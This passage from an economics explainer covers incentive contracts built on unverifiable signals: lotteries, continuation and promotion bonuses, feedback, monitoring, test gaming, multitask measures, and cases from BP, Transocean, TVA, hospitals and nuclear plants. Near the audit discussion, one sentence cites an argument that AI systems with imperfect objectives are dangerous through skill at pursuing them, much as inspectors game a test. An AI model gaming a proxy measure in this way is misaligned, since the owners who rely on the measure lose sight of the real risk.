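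Chen and colleagues analyse contracts of this type when the two sides receive different but related signals, each either good or bad. Some money must go to waste in at least one situation. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best contract makes either the agent's pay depend only on the principal's signal, as at the plant, or the principal's cost depend only on the agent's signal. The first form tends to be best when the principal has the more precise information, and the second when the agent does.

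MacLeod claimed that the agent's pay should always depend only on the principal's evaluation. In his model, the agent's signal reveals nothing about effort that the principal's signal doesn't. Chen and colleagues show that his proof is invalid. The claim still holds in his setting if each side's signal has only two values, but they give a counterexample with three values.

A verifiable record can replace the team's opinion as the check on the owner, and the team can't use the record to threaten her. If the maintenance log matched the test result three times in four, the price of credibility would fall from 0.5*c* to about 0.17*c*. Bester and Münster find the same role for a public signal in their model. The principal gains from making the signal more precise, even though the agent's wage may not depend on it, because it helps keep her evaluations honest.

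### Replacing the charity with a lottery

Lang shows that a lottery can replace the charity if the agent is more averse to risk than the principal. In the pump example, the contractor's satisfaction is the square root of his pay in thousands of dollars. Suppose his work passes the owner's inspection with probability 0.8 if he is careful and 0.4 if he isn't. If a court could check the result, the owner would pay him $12,250 for a pass and $1,000 for a fail, which averages $10,000 if he is careful.

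When no court can check whether he passed, she can promise him $12,250 for a pass and a lottery ticket for a fail. The ticket gives him roughly one chance in twelve of winning $150,000, and otherwise nothing. It costs her $12,250 on average, the same as paying him $1,000 and giving $11,250 to charity, so she can't save money by failing him. But he values the ticket no more than a guaranteed $1,000, so he has the same reason to take care as before.

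The lottery's advantage over the charity is that no outsider receives money the two of them would rather keep. After the draw, he won't give up the prize if he has won, and she won't pay him more if he has lost. The draw must happen as soon as she gives her verdict, because until it does they would both prefer to settle for a fixed sum. Lang acknowledges that the lottery can't prevent them from renegotiating between the work and the verdict.

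If the contractor can judge his own work, he and the owner need the lottery only when they disagree. If both report honestly, they never use it, and the owner's average cost falls back to $10,000. In Lang's model, this is true even if the agent only sometimes forms an opinion, as long as that opinion is never wrong.

Lang suggests that stock options and arbitration with an uncertain outcome can serve as such lotteries, which may help explain why so much pay depends on luck. Arbitration seems the closer match because it follows a dispute, whereas firms often grant options to people whose work they are happy with. Neither would help at the chemical plant, where the inspection team doesn't mind risk. The team would value a lottery ticket at its average payout, so it would lose nothing by failing the test.

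## Tying pay to the decision to continue or stop

The owner may use the team's interim test result, which no court can check, to make a decision that a court can check, such as whether to continue a project or whom to promote. If she promises a bonus that depends on this decision, a court can enforce the promise, so she needs neither a reputation nor a charity to take the money.

Suppose the team refurbishes an old tank. After the interim test, the owner either puts the tank into service or scraps it. Under her contract, the team receives 2.5*c* if the tank goes into service. In service, the tank earns her 12.5*c*, but a disaster would cost her 5,000*c*. All the risk of disaster comes after the test. The team's care affects only the tank's condition, which the test reveals. To match the running example, the risk of disaster must then be 0.0005 after a pass and 0.003 after a fail.

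After a pass, the expected loss from a disaster is 2.5*c*, so the tank is worth 10*c* to the owner, and she keeps it and pays the bonus. After a fail, the expected loss is 15*c*, so she scraps the tank. A careful team therefore collects 2.5*c* four times in five, or 2*c* on average, and a careless one collects it twice in five, just as they would if a court could read the test result. After a pass, the owner could avoid paying the bonus only by scrapping a tank worth four times as much.

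### When the owner would go ahead anyway

The bonus works only if going ahead is worth more than 2.5*c* to the owner after a pass and less than 2.5*c* after a fail. Whether this holds depends on how much the tank earns.

| Tank's earnings | Value of going ahead after a pass | Value of going ahead after a fail | Owner's decision if going ahead costs her a 2.5*c* bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4*c* | 1.5*c* | −11*c* | Always scraps the tank |
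| 12.5*c* | 10*c* | −2.5*c* | Goes ahead only after a pass |
| 16*c* | 13.5*c* | *c* | Goes ahead only after a pass |
| 100*c* | 97.5*c* | 85*c* | Always goes ahead |

In the last row, the team collects the bonus whether the tank passes or fails, so it has no reason to take care. The owner could commit herself to scrapping failed tanks by raising the bonus above 85*c*. But she would then pay at least 68*c* on average and lose a valuable tank after every fail, while careful work saves her only 5*c* in expected losses.

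For rare disasters, the bonus works only within a narrow range of earnings, in this case from 5*c* to 17.5*c*. If *c* is $20,000, the tank must earn between $100,000 and $350,000 while exposing the owner to a loss of $100 million. Most tanks worth refurbishing probably earn more than that, and so might a new AI model that could cause a disaster. The method suits projects that often turn out not to be worth finishing, such as prototypes.

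After a fail, the tank that earns 16*c* is still worth *c*, but the bonus makes the owner scrap it. Both sides would gain by agreeing on a smaller bonus. If the owner makes the final offer, she can pay the team almost nothing without weakening its incentive to work. She can't credibly threaten to scrap the tank after a pass, because the team knows she would rather pay 2.5*c* than lose 13.5*c*. But if they split the gain after a fail equally, the team gets 0.5*c* for failing. The bonus for passing must then rise to 3*c*, which raises the owner's average payment to 2.5*c*.

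The owner must also learn something about the tank from the test. If she learns only how carefully the team follows procedures, and she already trusts the team, she will attribute a failed test to bad luck. The tank that earns 12.5*c* is then worth 7.5*c* to her after either result, so she always goes ahead. Renegotiation had the same weakness when the signal was whether the contractor stayed late.

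### Stopping for reasons unrelated to effort

An owner may also cancel a project because she has found a better use for her money. If, for such reasons, she scraps half the tanks that pass, the bonus must double to 5*c*, because the team collects it half as often.

In *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, Bozzoli and Pommey (2026) study this kind of cancellation. In their model, the agent first makes an effort. The principal then privately learns what her best alternative is worth, and either cancels the project or lets it finish. A court can check the final outcome, so the contract can promise the agent a bonus for success as well as a fee if the principal cancels. Both sides are risk-neutral, and the agent's pay can't be negative.

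Consider a project that succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if he doesn't. If the principal always finishes it, a bonus of 2.5*c* for success is enough to make him work. If she finishes it only half the time, she needs a bonus of 5*c*. Say the project is worth 9*c* on average before she pays the agent. Finishing it leaves her only 5*c* after an expected bonus of 4*c*, so without a cancellation fee she would cancel for any alternative worth more than 5*c*. The agent foresees this and wants a still larger bonus.

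A cancellation fee makes her less likely to cancel, so the bonus can be smaller. The fee she chooses depends on her alternatives. If their values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 8*c*, and the project is worth nothing on average without effort, her best contract has a fee of about 0.55*c*, and she finishes the project half the time. Their combined payoff would be highest if she cancelled only for alternatives worth more than 9*c*, and so finished the project about 68% of the time.

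She offers the agent less protection when the project is more valuable. If it is worth 12*c*, her best contract has no fee, because the project's value already gives her enough reason to continue. But she finishes it only about 68% of the time, when 78% would be best. Bozzoli and Pommey find that contracts without a fee always lead to too many cancellations. A legal minimum fee can correct this. For the 9*c* project, it would be about 3*c*, so she would expect to pay the agent the same amount whether she cancelled or continued, and pay would no longer influence her decision. For projects of very low value, she may choose such a high fee that she cancels too rarely, and a legal minimum can't correct that.

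If her alternatives are poor enough, she commits to finishing every project. When their values follow an exponential distribution, she does this if their mean is 2*c* or less.

These results don't carry over directly to the tank, because Bozzoli and Pommey deliberately exclude the use of cancellation to discipline the agent. If the owner paid the team a fee after scrapping a failed tank, she would have to add the same amount to the bonus for passing. The fee would raise the team's pay without improving its incentives.

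### Promotion and dismissal

A promotion is also easy to verify. Some law firms and universities use an up-or-out rule, under which they either promote a junior employee at a higher salary or dismiss him. Kahn and Huberman analysed these contracts in 1988 for the case where the employee learns skills useful only to his employer, and only the employer sees how well he has learned them.

Suppose a trainee is worth 6*c* more than a new recruit if he passes his evaluation and *c* more if he fails. Promotion raises his pay by 2.5*c*. If the firm could keep him at his old salary, it would do so even after a pass, by claiming that he had failed. Under the up-or-out rule, dismissing him after a pass would save the firm 2.5*c* but lose it 6*c*, so it promotes him. After a fail, it dismisses him, although he would be worth keeping at his old salary.

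These unnecessary dismissals cost the firm 0.2*c* on average if the trainee works hard and passes four times in five. Giving unpaid bonuses to charity would cost 0.5*c*, so this example fits Bester and Münster's preference for firing. But if even a failed trainee were worth more than 2.5*c* above a new recruit, the firm would promote everyone. The rule also fails if the firm can rehire dismissed trainees at their old salary.

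Knowing more about an employee can make it harder for the employer to carry out a threat. In Crémer's (1995) model in *Arm's Length Relationships*, easier access to information about an employee's performance can weaken his incentives because it makes the employer's commitment not to renegotiate less credible.

In the inspection example, half of all teams are talented, as before. With care, talented teams always pass the test, and the others pass with probability 0.6. The owner wants to keep talented teams. If she sees only the test result, she can infer that a careful team that fails isn't talented, so she replaces it with a new one that might be. A team that values its job at 2.5*c* or more will therefore take care in order to keep it.

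If the owner can easily discover talent directly, she will keep talented teams even when they fail the test and replace untalented ones even when they pass. The result then no longer affects whether a team keeps its job, so no team has a reason to take care. Before hiring anyone, she would therefore prefer to have no way of discovering talent directly. This holds only if she can't commit to ignoring the information and it would change whom she keeps. If she could pay a bonus for passing the test, she wouldn't need to stay uninformed.

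### Telling the agent how he is doing

When a project is stopped after a failed test, the agent also learns that he failed. When the work continues, employers must decide whether to share a result that only they have seen, because knowing it can affect how hard the agent works afterwards.

*The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations* (Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico, 2002) studies an agent who works for two periods and can't see his results. His effort in each period determines the probability of success in that period. He is risk-neutral, and his pay can't be negative. The contract can depend on both results whether or not he learns the first one before the second period.

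If pay rates are fixed and the cost of effort is quadratic, feedback generally increases a worker's total effort, because he can adjust his later effort to what he still stands to gain. But it also increases the wage bill. A division manager whose rewards depend on output and not on wages would therefore choose to give feedback even if the firm would rather she didn't.

Lizzeri and colleagues find that keeping the first result secret is cheaper when the principal can choose the best pay scheme for each case. Suppose the inspection team takes two interim tests, each requiring effort that costs *c*, and a court can check both results at the end. If the first result stays secret, the owner can offer the same bonus as in the two-year charity scheme, 4.17*c* for passing both tests, and pays 2.67*c* on average.

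If the team learns that it failed the first test, it will stop taking care unless it can still earn something. The owner then has to offer 2.5*c* for passing only the second test. Because the team now loses less by failing the first test, she also has to raise the reward for passing both to 5.63*c*, which brings her average payment to 4*c*. She could instead let the team give up after failing the first test, but she would still pay 2.8*c* on average and get less careful work than if she kept the first result secret.

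This finding holds whether the principal wants a certain total effort or a certain average effort in each period, as long as she doesn't care how later effort responds to the first result. The cost of effort must also rise steeply enough to make it burdensome to work much harder after a success than after a failure, or the reverse. Finally, the principal must be able to keep the first result secret, which the owner can't do when the team sees its own test.

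The principal can benefit from telling the agent about his ability even when she wouldn't benefit from telling him his results. In an example from Lizzeri and colleagues, half of all agents produce nothing of value however hard they work, while the effort of the others is worth twice the average. Revealing ability lets the first group stop working in the second period, and the principal gets the same expected value for less money. In this model, ability affects what effort is worth to the principal but not the agent's chance of success. In Ostrizek's argument for vague evaluations, ability does affect the chance of success, so bad news makes agents harder to motivate.

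### Good news, bad news and later effort

Chen and Chiu (2011), in *Interim Performance Evaluation in Contract Design*, study a project in which good early work makes later effort more productive. Good news about the first stage therefore encourages the agent, but after bad news the principal has to offer a larger bonus to keep him working.

In two example projects, late effort costs *c*, early effort costs almost nothing, and the first stage turns out well half the time if the agent works. The contract pays a bonus only for final success, but if there is an evaluation, the size of the bonus can depend on the result.

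| | Chance of final success after good news, without and with late effort | Chance after bad news, without and with late effort | Average pay without an evaluation | Average pay with an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 2.2*c* | 3*c* |
| Second project | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.05 and 0.25 | 1.75*c* | 1.63*c* |

In the first project, late effort hardly helps after bad news, so the bonus after bad news must be 10*c*. With a bonus that large, the agent would prefer a bad first stage unless the principal also raises the bonus after good news from 2.5*c* to 3.75*c*. In the second project, late effort helps more after bad news, and an idle agent would rarely succeed, so a bonus of 5*c* is enough and the evaluation saves money.

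Chen and Chiu give the exact condition that determines whether the evaluation raises costs for a principal who wants the agent to work whatever the news. It depends on the ratio of the chance of success without late effort to the amount that late effort adds to that chance. If this ratio is higher after bad news than after good news, as in the first project, the evaluation raises her costs. Otherwise, it lowers her costs or leaves them unchanged, provided that the agent's cost of early effort is low enough relative to that of late effort.

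The principal could also let the agent give up after bad news. In the first project, this would cut average pay to *c* and lower the chance of success by five percentage points. She would prefer this arrangement to having no evaluation if success is worth less than 24*c* to her.

When only the principal sees the evaluation, she is tempted to report good news, because the agent would then work on the second project for a bonus of 2.5*c* instead of 5*c*. To make good news believable, she has to pay him an extra 0.63*c* whenever she announces it. This costs her 0.31*c* on average, more than the 0.13*c* that the evaluation saves.

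Chen and Chiu differ from Lizzeri and colleagues, who always favour secrecy, because in Chen and Chiu's model a contract can use the evaluation only if the principal tells the agent the result. They show that if she could keep the result secret and still base pay on it later, secrecy would again cost no more than disclosure.

### When better private monitoring makes things worse

*Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (Zhu, 2018) considers a principal who repeatedly monitors an agent and alone sees the results, with no floor on the agent's pay. The best contract pays a flat wage. After each period the principal reports a pass or a fail, and a fail leads to dismissal with some fixed probability. To keep her honest, the contract makes her equally well off with either report, so the agent bears the whole loss when a dismissal ends a valuable relationship.

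Because the reports don't affect her own future payoff, she reports in whatever way gives the agent the strongest reason to work today. She therefore fails him whenever she sees anything more likely under low effort, however weak the evidence.

Suppose a careful agent never makes a serious mistake, and a careless one makes one on one day in a thousand. A serious mistake is excellent evidence of carelessness, and dismissing people for it never harms a careful agent. Now the principal installs software that gives a daily rating, which is bad on 50% of days if the agent is careful and 51% if he isn't. A bad rating is very weak evidence of carelessness, but care changes its probability ten times as much as it changes the probability of a mistake. The principal will therefore dismiss the agent after any bad rating, which a careful agent gets half the time.

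Both sides foresee this when they write the contract, so they reduce the probability of dismissal after a fail. In Zhu's model it can fall to zero, and then the agent stops working. As the time between reports becomes very short, new information has this effect on a system that worked well if it meets three conditions:

- It is weak evidence of low effort.
- Effort changes the probability of a bad signal by enough, compared with the old information, that the principal will act on it.
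- Bad signals are common enough to make unnecessary dismissals expensive.

The principal would do better if she could promise to wait for stronger evidence, but nobody could tell whether she had kept that promise. In earlier models by Levin, MacLeod and Fuchs, she can commit to waiting, and better monitoring never hurts. Zhu considers such commitment implausible, so the case against better monitoring depends on whether Zhu is right. The problem also arises only if she alone sees the information.

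Looking less often can help if each look reveals only the agent's cumulative performance, because small daily differences then add up to stronger evidence before she has to report. But if she waits too long, dismissal is so far away that it hardly affects what the agent does today, so the best interval is somewhere in between. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), the principal chooses what kind of evidence to collect, and the best choice is occasional bad news that leads to immediate dismissal. The longer the agent stays in the job, the more he has to lose from dismissal, and the bad news becomes rarer and more precise.

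## When the signal improves and the outcome does not

Reputation, bonus pools and promotions can all make pay depend on a test that no court can check. They help the owner only if whatever the inspection team does to pass also makes the tank safer. Once pay depends on the test, the team has a reason to look for easier ways to pass, such as rehearsing the procedures the owner usually tries or cleaning up the few valves she looks at.

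### Passing the test without doing the work

Suppose the team can game the test at a cost of 0.3*c*. Gaming raises its chance of passing to 0.8, just as careful work does, but leaves the risk of disaster where it was. With the bonus of 2.5*c*, the team has three options:

| What the team does | Cost to the team | Chance of passing | Expected bonus | What the team has left | Yearly risk of disaster |
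|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.4 | *c* | *c* | 0.002 |
| Careful work | *c* | 0.8 | 2*c* | *c* | 0.001 |
| Gaming | 0.3*c* | 0.8 | 2*c* | 1.7*c* | 0.002 |

The team will game the test. The owner pays 2*c* on average and sees the pass rate she expected from a careful team, but the risk does not fall.

Raising the bonus doesn't help, because gaming and careful work earn it equally often. A larger bonus makes both more attractive by the same amount, so gaming keeps its advantage of 0.7*c*. The test's likelihood ratio is 0.5 when we compare careful work with doing nothing, but 1 when we compare it with gaming, so a pass doesn't help distinguish careful work from gaming.

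The owner could pay the bonus only if the team passes the test and no disaster follows. But over a thousand years, a team that games the test would lose its bonus to a disaster only about one more time than a careful team would. The bonus would therefore have to be 875*c*, and the average payment would be about 699*c*.

An audit is much cheaper. Suppose someone examines the team's work after every pass, and the team loses its bonus if the auditor finds gaming. If the audit catches a fraction *a* of gaming, a team that games has

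2*c*(1 − *a*) − 0.3*c*

left on average. This is no more than the *c* it would have left from careful work if *a* is at least 0.35, so an audit that misses almost two-thirds of gaming is still good enough. A worse audit can also work if the bonus is larger. One that catches 20% of gaming requires a bonus of 4.38*c* and an average payment of 3.5*c*, and one that catches 10% requires a bonus of 8.75*c* and an average payment of 7*c*. These figures leave out the auditor's fee.

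False accusations make the auditor's job harder. If the auditor wrongly cancels one honest bonus in ten, the owner has to raise the bonus to 2.78*c* to keep careful work worthwhile, and the audit has to catch about 42% of gaming. The owner would save money by making false accusations herself, so she needs an auditor the team trusts.

The required catch rate depends on how much effort gaming takes. If practice reduced that effort to nothing, the audit would have to catch half of all cases, so an audit that is good enough in the first year may not be good enough in the fifth. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the related argument that the danger from AI systems with imperfect objectives comes from great skill at pursuing them.

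Gaming does further harm if the owner relies on the test for other decisions. In the earlier example, she put a refurbished tank into service after it passed because it was then worth 10*c* to her before the bonus. If the team games the test, she learns nothing about the tank from a pass. A tank refurbished without care has an expected disaster loss of 10*c*, so one that earns 12.5*c* is worth only 2.5*c*, and she pays all of that to the team as the bonus.

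### Several tasks, one measure

A team can neglect the tank without cheating, by spending its time on the parts of the job that count towards its pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who divide their effort among several tasks. Its main illustration is a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a state test.

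In the simplest version of the model, the principal can measure one task and has no measure of the other. The best rate of pay for the measured task is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The *C* terms describe how the burden of each task grows, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much of the unmeasured task the agent gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator adjusts for risk, using the agent's risk aversion *r* and the noise in the measure *σ*², and equals 1 if the measure is exact.

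Suppose the owner can measure exactly how much time the team spends on its maintenance log, but not how much it spends on the welds. An extra hour is worth $100 to her if spent on the log and $300 if spent on the welds. If each hour on the log displaces a quarter of an hour on the welds, the best rate to pay for work on the log is $25 an hour. If it displaces a third of an hour, the best rate is zero. If it displaces half an hour, she would want to charge the team for working on the log, even though that work is useful and she can measure it perfectly.

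Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much attention he gives to detail, and without that attention the job is worthless. Working on speed and working on detail tire him equally. The best linear contract is then a fixed wage, even if he doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for speed would lead him to put all his effort into speed.

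This result depends on what the builder would do without a bonus. In the model, he is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he spends them, so on a fixed wage he does what the homeowner asks. In the running example, all careful work is a burden, so the team would do none of it on a fixed wage. Real inspectors are probably somewhere in between. The more care they would take out of professional pride, the stronger the case for leaving a poor measure out of their pay.

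The model also suggests two ways to encourage work that the principal can't measure. One is to weaken the rewards for whatever competes with it. If the inspectors share in a bonus for the plant's output, the owner can make them more careful by cutting that bonus, without having to measure care. The other is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and those that are hard to measure to another, with weaker ones. This works only if the tasks can be separated. An inspector and a production worker can have different pay, but a plant manager deciding whether to shut a unit down for repairs has to weigh the repairs against the lost output himself.

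Actual pay partly fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees at the time paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have less reason to sacrifice it for this month's sales. In a literature review, Prendergast (1999) predicts more broadly that employers will rarely use explicit contracts to judge complex jobs.

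### A measure that is right on average

A measure can also mislead when there is only one task, if it overstates the value of the work on some days and understates it on others. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that a contract based on something other than the principal's true objective generally does not provide ideal incentives, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. How well the contract works depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective.

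Suppose the faults at the plant are well hidden on half of all days. On those days, an hour of care adds one point to the team's score and is worth $300 to the owner. On the other days, the faults are in plain view, so an hour adds three points but is worth only $100, because someone else would probably have noticed them. Over the year, an hour adds an average of two points and is worth an average of $200, so the score looks like a fair measure. But the team can tell which kind of day it is, and the owner can't.

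Suppose also that care becomes more tiring as the day goes on, so that the burden of continuing is equivalent to $100 an hour after one hour, $200 after two and $300 after three. The owner would like three hours of care when the faults are hidden and one hour when they are obvious. Her best single rate is $60 a point, which leads the team to work 0.6 hours when the faults are hidden and 1.8 hours when they are obvious. The gain from the team's work, after subtracting the burden, averages $90 a day instead of the ideal $250.

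The owner needs a score that gives more points for finding hidden faults, or a discretionary top-up like the one Baker and his co-authors proposed for valves that are hard to reach. A more precise score would not fix the problem, because the score in the example already has no noise.

### Injury rates at Texas City

Biais and colleagues begin their paper with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended an independent review, and BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. Rodriguez et al. (2011) report in *Impact of BP Baker Report* that the panel conducted interviews and surveys, visited refineries and reviewed documents.

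Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel found BP had greatly improved its personal injury rate and mistakenly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Personal injuries are mostly things like falls and cut hands. Handrails and gloves help prevent those injuries, but process safety requires different work, such as fixing faulty level gauges.

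Injury rates meet the criteria for a signal given in earlier sections, because injuries are common enough for the rate to respond within a year when a company tries to reduce them, and an outsider can check the records. But the rate responds mainly to effort on personal safety. A refinery that moved staff from testing alarms to supervising work on ladders could lower its injury rate while increasing its risk of an explosion.

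Managers' pay seems to have made matters worse. According to Maslen and Hopkins (2014), in *Do incentives work?*, analyses of BP's disasters found that its incentives worked against process safety. They add that companies had historically left indicators of major accident risk out of their bonuses, and that the analyses recommended including them.

The absence of explosions was no better a guide. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without an accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well and may breed complacency.

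After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, improve its incident reporting and use new indicators to measure safety. Hopkins and Maslen's *Risky Rewards* (2015) addresses the separate question of whether such indicators should affect pay, drawing partly on a study of bonus arrangements in eleven companies in hazardous industries. A study of that size can show what companies reward and how managers think about it, but eleven companies have too few major accidents to show whether the bonuses prevent them.

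### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, which owned the rig and employed nine of the dead, later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, by its own statistics. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for an explanation, and Transocean (2011) replied by detailing how it had calculated its executives' bonuses.

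Safety made up 25% of the target bonus, cash flow 50%, and progress on new rigs and a computer system the rest. The safety part had two equal components:

- **The injury rate** counted deaths and injuries that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. The target was 0.73 and the result 0.74, so the formula gave 95.2% of the target payment.
- **The severity rate** added up scores for how much harm each incident could have done, again per 200,000 hours. The target was 38.0 and the result 35.4, so the formula gave 134.8%.

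Taken together, the formula would have paid executives 115% of the target for safety in the year of Deepwater Horizon.

Neither component gave much weight to a catastrophe. The injury rate counts a death as one case, the same as a wound that needs stitches. For example, a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year at a rate of 0.74 would have 148 cases, and nine deaths would be only 6% of them. The severity rate was better in principle because it was designed to recognise near misses, but its scale ran from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a fatality, with no higher score for an incident that could destroy a rig.

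The two components also differed in who could check them. An outsider could compare the injury rate with medical and employment records. The managers responsible for the rig or site where an incident happened produced the initial severity score by entering facts such as the weight of a dropped object and the height of its fall into a calculator, and the company reviewed the result.

The board's compensation committee departed from the formula. The chief executive recommended paying nothing for the injury rate, and the committee agreed because of the deaths. It still paid for the severity rate, so the safety part of the bonus paid 67.4% of its target. The whole bonus paid 44.8% of its target, and safety contributed about 17 percentage points of that, more than a third of what the executives received. Giving up the injury-rate payment reduced the chief executive's bonus by about $107,000. His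 target bonus was $900,000, and his long-term award had a target value of $5.4 million.

The committee had been harsher before. It paid nothing for safety in 2008, largely because of fatalities, and no bonus at all in 2009, after deaths in four regions within a short time. A rule that cancelled the bonus after any death would have resembled paying the inspection team only if it passed its test and there was no disaster. But the committee used its discretion, so an executive couldn't have known in advance how much a fatal accident would reduce his bonus. The executives gave their safety bonuses away after public criticism, including from the US Secretary of the Interior (*Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*, Oil & Gas Journal).

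Transocean's figures may well have been accurate. Its staff on some 120 other rigs could have had fewer injuries in 2010 than ever before. That would have been a real achievement, but it had little to do with whether a well would blow out.

### When people can hide the bad news

Another weakness of injury rates is that the people whose bonus depends on them are often the first to know about an injury. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant replaces the interim test with a bonus of 2.5*c* for a year without a recorded near miss. A careful team has a near miss one year in five and a careless team three years in five, and neither has more than one in a year. If every near miss is recorded, the bonus works exactly as well as the test.

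But the team can hide a near miss at some cost to itself, such as the trouble of repairing the damage quietly and the risk of being found out. If this cost is less than 2.5*c*, the team will hide the near miss. Being careful prevents an average of 0.4 near misses a year, so it then saves the team only 0.4 times the cost of hiding one. That saving is less than *c*, so a team that is willing to hide near misses has no reason to prevent them. The owner pays 2.5*c* every year, sees a perfect record, and no longer gets warnings about which valve is about to fail.

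Shared bonuses add pressure from colleagues. If four inspectors split the bonus equally and one forfeits it by reporting a cut hand, he loses a quarter of the money and the others lose three-quarters.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, paid a maintenance contractor bonuses for low injury rates at its nuclear plants. According to the US Department of Justice, the contractor's safety manager concealed or misclassified more than 80 injuries between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and the contractor collected over $2.5 million in bonuses as a result. The contractor later settled for $6.2 million, and in 2013 a court sentenced the manager to six and a half years in prison. A court could establish the true injury count only years later, after a criminal investigation.

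We can't tell from one prosecution how often injuries are hidden. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research on safety incentive programmes in 2012, it found only two studies of their effect on injury reporting. Neither found any effect, though several experts told the office that programmes rewarding low counts could discourage reporting. The incentive to hide injuries is clear, but there is little evidence on how large its effect is on average. Hidden injuries are hard to study because researchers usually start from the records that workers and managers fill in.

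Paying for each report would replace one problem with two others, because careless teams have more near misses to report and any team can report trivial ones. The earlier bonus for finding a hairline crack avoids both, because only careful teams find cracks and the owner can go and look at them.

### Treatments and deaths in hospitals

Hospitals have better grounds for believing that a signal tracks the outcome, because clinical trials can show which treatments save lives. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) asked how much data it would take to notice that one hospital treats heart attacks worse than another. They compared two imaginary hospitals with identical patients, each admitting 450 heart attack patients a year. The signal was the share of patients who received proven treatments, such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs. They estimated that full use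 of these treatments would cut the death rate from 30% to 14%.

Suppose one hospital uses none of the treatments and 30% of its patients die, while another gives them to 31% of the patients who could benefit and 25% of its patients die. Detecting the difference by comparing deaths would take 1,350 patients in each hospital, or three years of data. Comparing treatments would take 27 patients in each. In the extreme case, with death rates of 30% and 29%, detecting the difference would take 73 years by comparing deaths and four months by comparing treatments.

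These figures slightly overstate the advantage of measuring treatment, because they set the worse hospital's treatment rate at zero. If the hospitals gave the treatments to 40% and 71% of patients, the same method would need about 46 patients at each, which is still very few. Mant and Hicks point out that most of their other assumptions exaggerate the effect of treatment on deaths, which makes deaths look more informative than they are.

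They also say that monitoring a treatment is inappropriate unless it has been shown to improve the outcome, a condition that BP's injury rates failed to meet. Even proven treatments are only part of good care, and a hospital's death rate may also depend on the skill of its cardiac arrest team. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care*, a review published in 2001, likewise describes measures of treatment as more sensitive than outcomes to differences in quality, but notes that outcomes can reflect every aspect of care.

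From 2003, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, tested tying pay to such measures in a scheme with Premier, an alliance of hospitals. For each of several conditions, the best tenth of participating hospitals received an extra 2% on their Medicare payments and the next tenth an extra 1%. Medicare ranked the hospitals mostly by the share of patients who received recommended care, which it could check against hospital records.

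In 2007, Peter Lindenauer and colleagues compared 207 hospitals in the scheme with 406 that published the same measures but earned no bonus. Over two years, scores on those measures rose by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more in the scheme's hospitals, after adjustment for differences between the groups. But in 2012, Ashish Jha and colleagues found no effect on deaths. They compared 252 hospitals in the scheme with 3,363 outside it, using the records of more than six million patients. Over six years, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.33% to 11.82% in the scheme and from 12.40% to 11.74% outside it.

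This result is possible even if the treatments worked and the hospitals didn't cheat. Mant and Hicks calculate that if 11 in a hundred patients would otherwise die, full use of the heart attack treatments would save about five of them. If that applied here, raising use by four percentage points would save about two lives per thousand patients, which even a very large study could easily miss. The bonus also had little left to improve, because the US hospitals were already giving most patients the recommended care, and a measure that can distinguish good hospitals from terrible ones may be of little use when there are no terrible ones in the group.

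A similar scheme in north-west England looked more successful at first. Matt Sutton and colleagues reported in 2012 that, over the first 18 months, the death rate from the conditions it covered fell by 1.3 percentage points more than it would have without the scheme. A 2014 follow-up by Søren Kristensen and colleagues found that this advantage had not lasted.

### Nuclear plants that rate one another

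After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years. They watch people at work and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, which makes staff more willing to discuss problems.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A court could read the number but would struggle to judge whether it was fair, as with the plant supervisor's written rating. The arrangement therefore depends on the inspectors' honesty.

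The nuclear inspectors have an unusually good reason to be honest. Another accident anywhere in the country could lead to the closure of every company's reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees summed up this situation in the title of his 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*. The insurer's members would also share the cost of the damage. An engineer who overrates a badly run plant therefore puts his own employer at risk.

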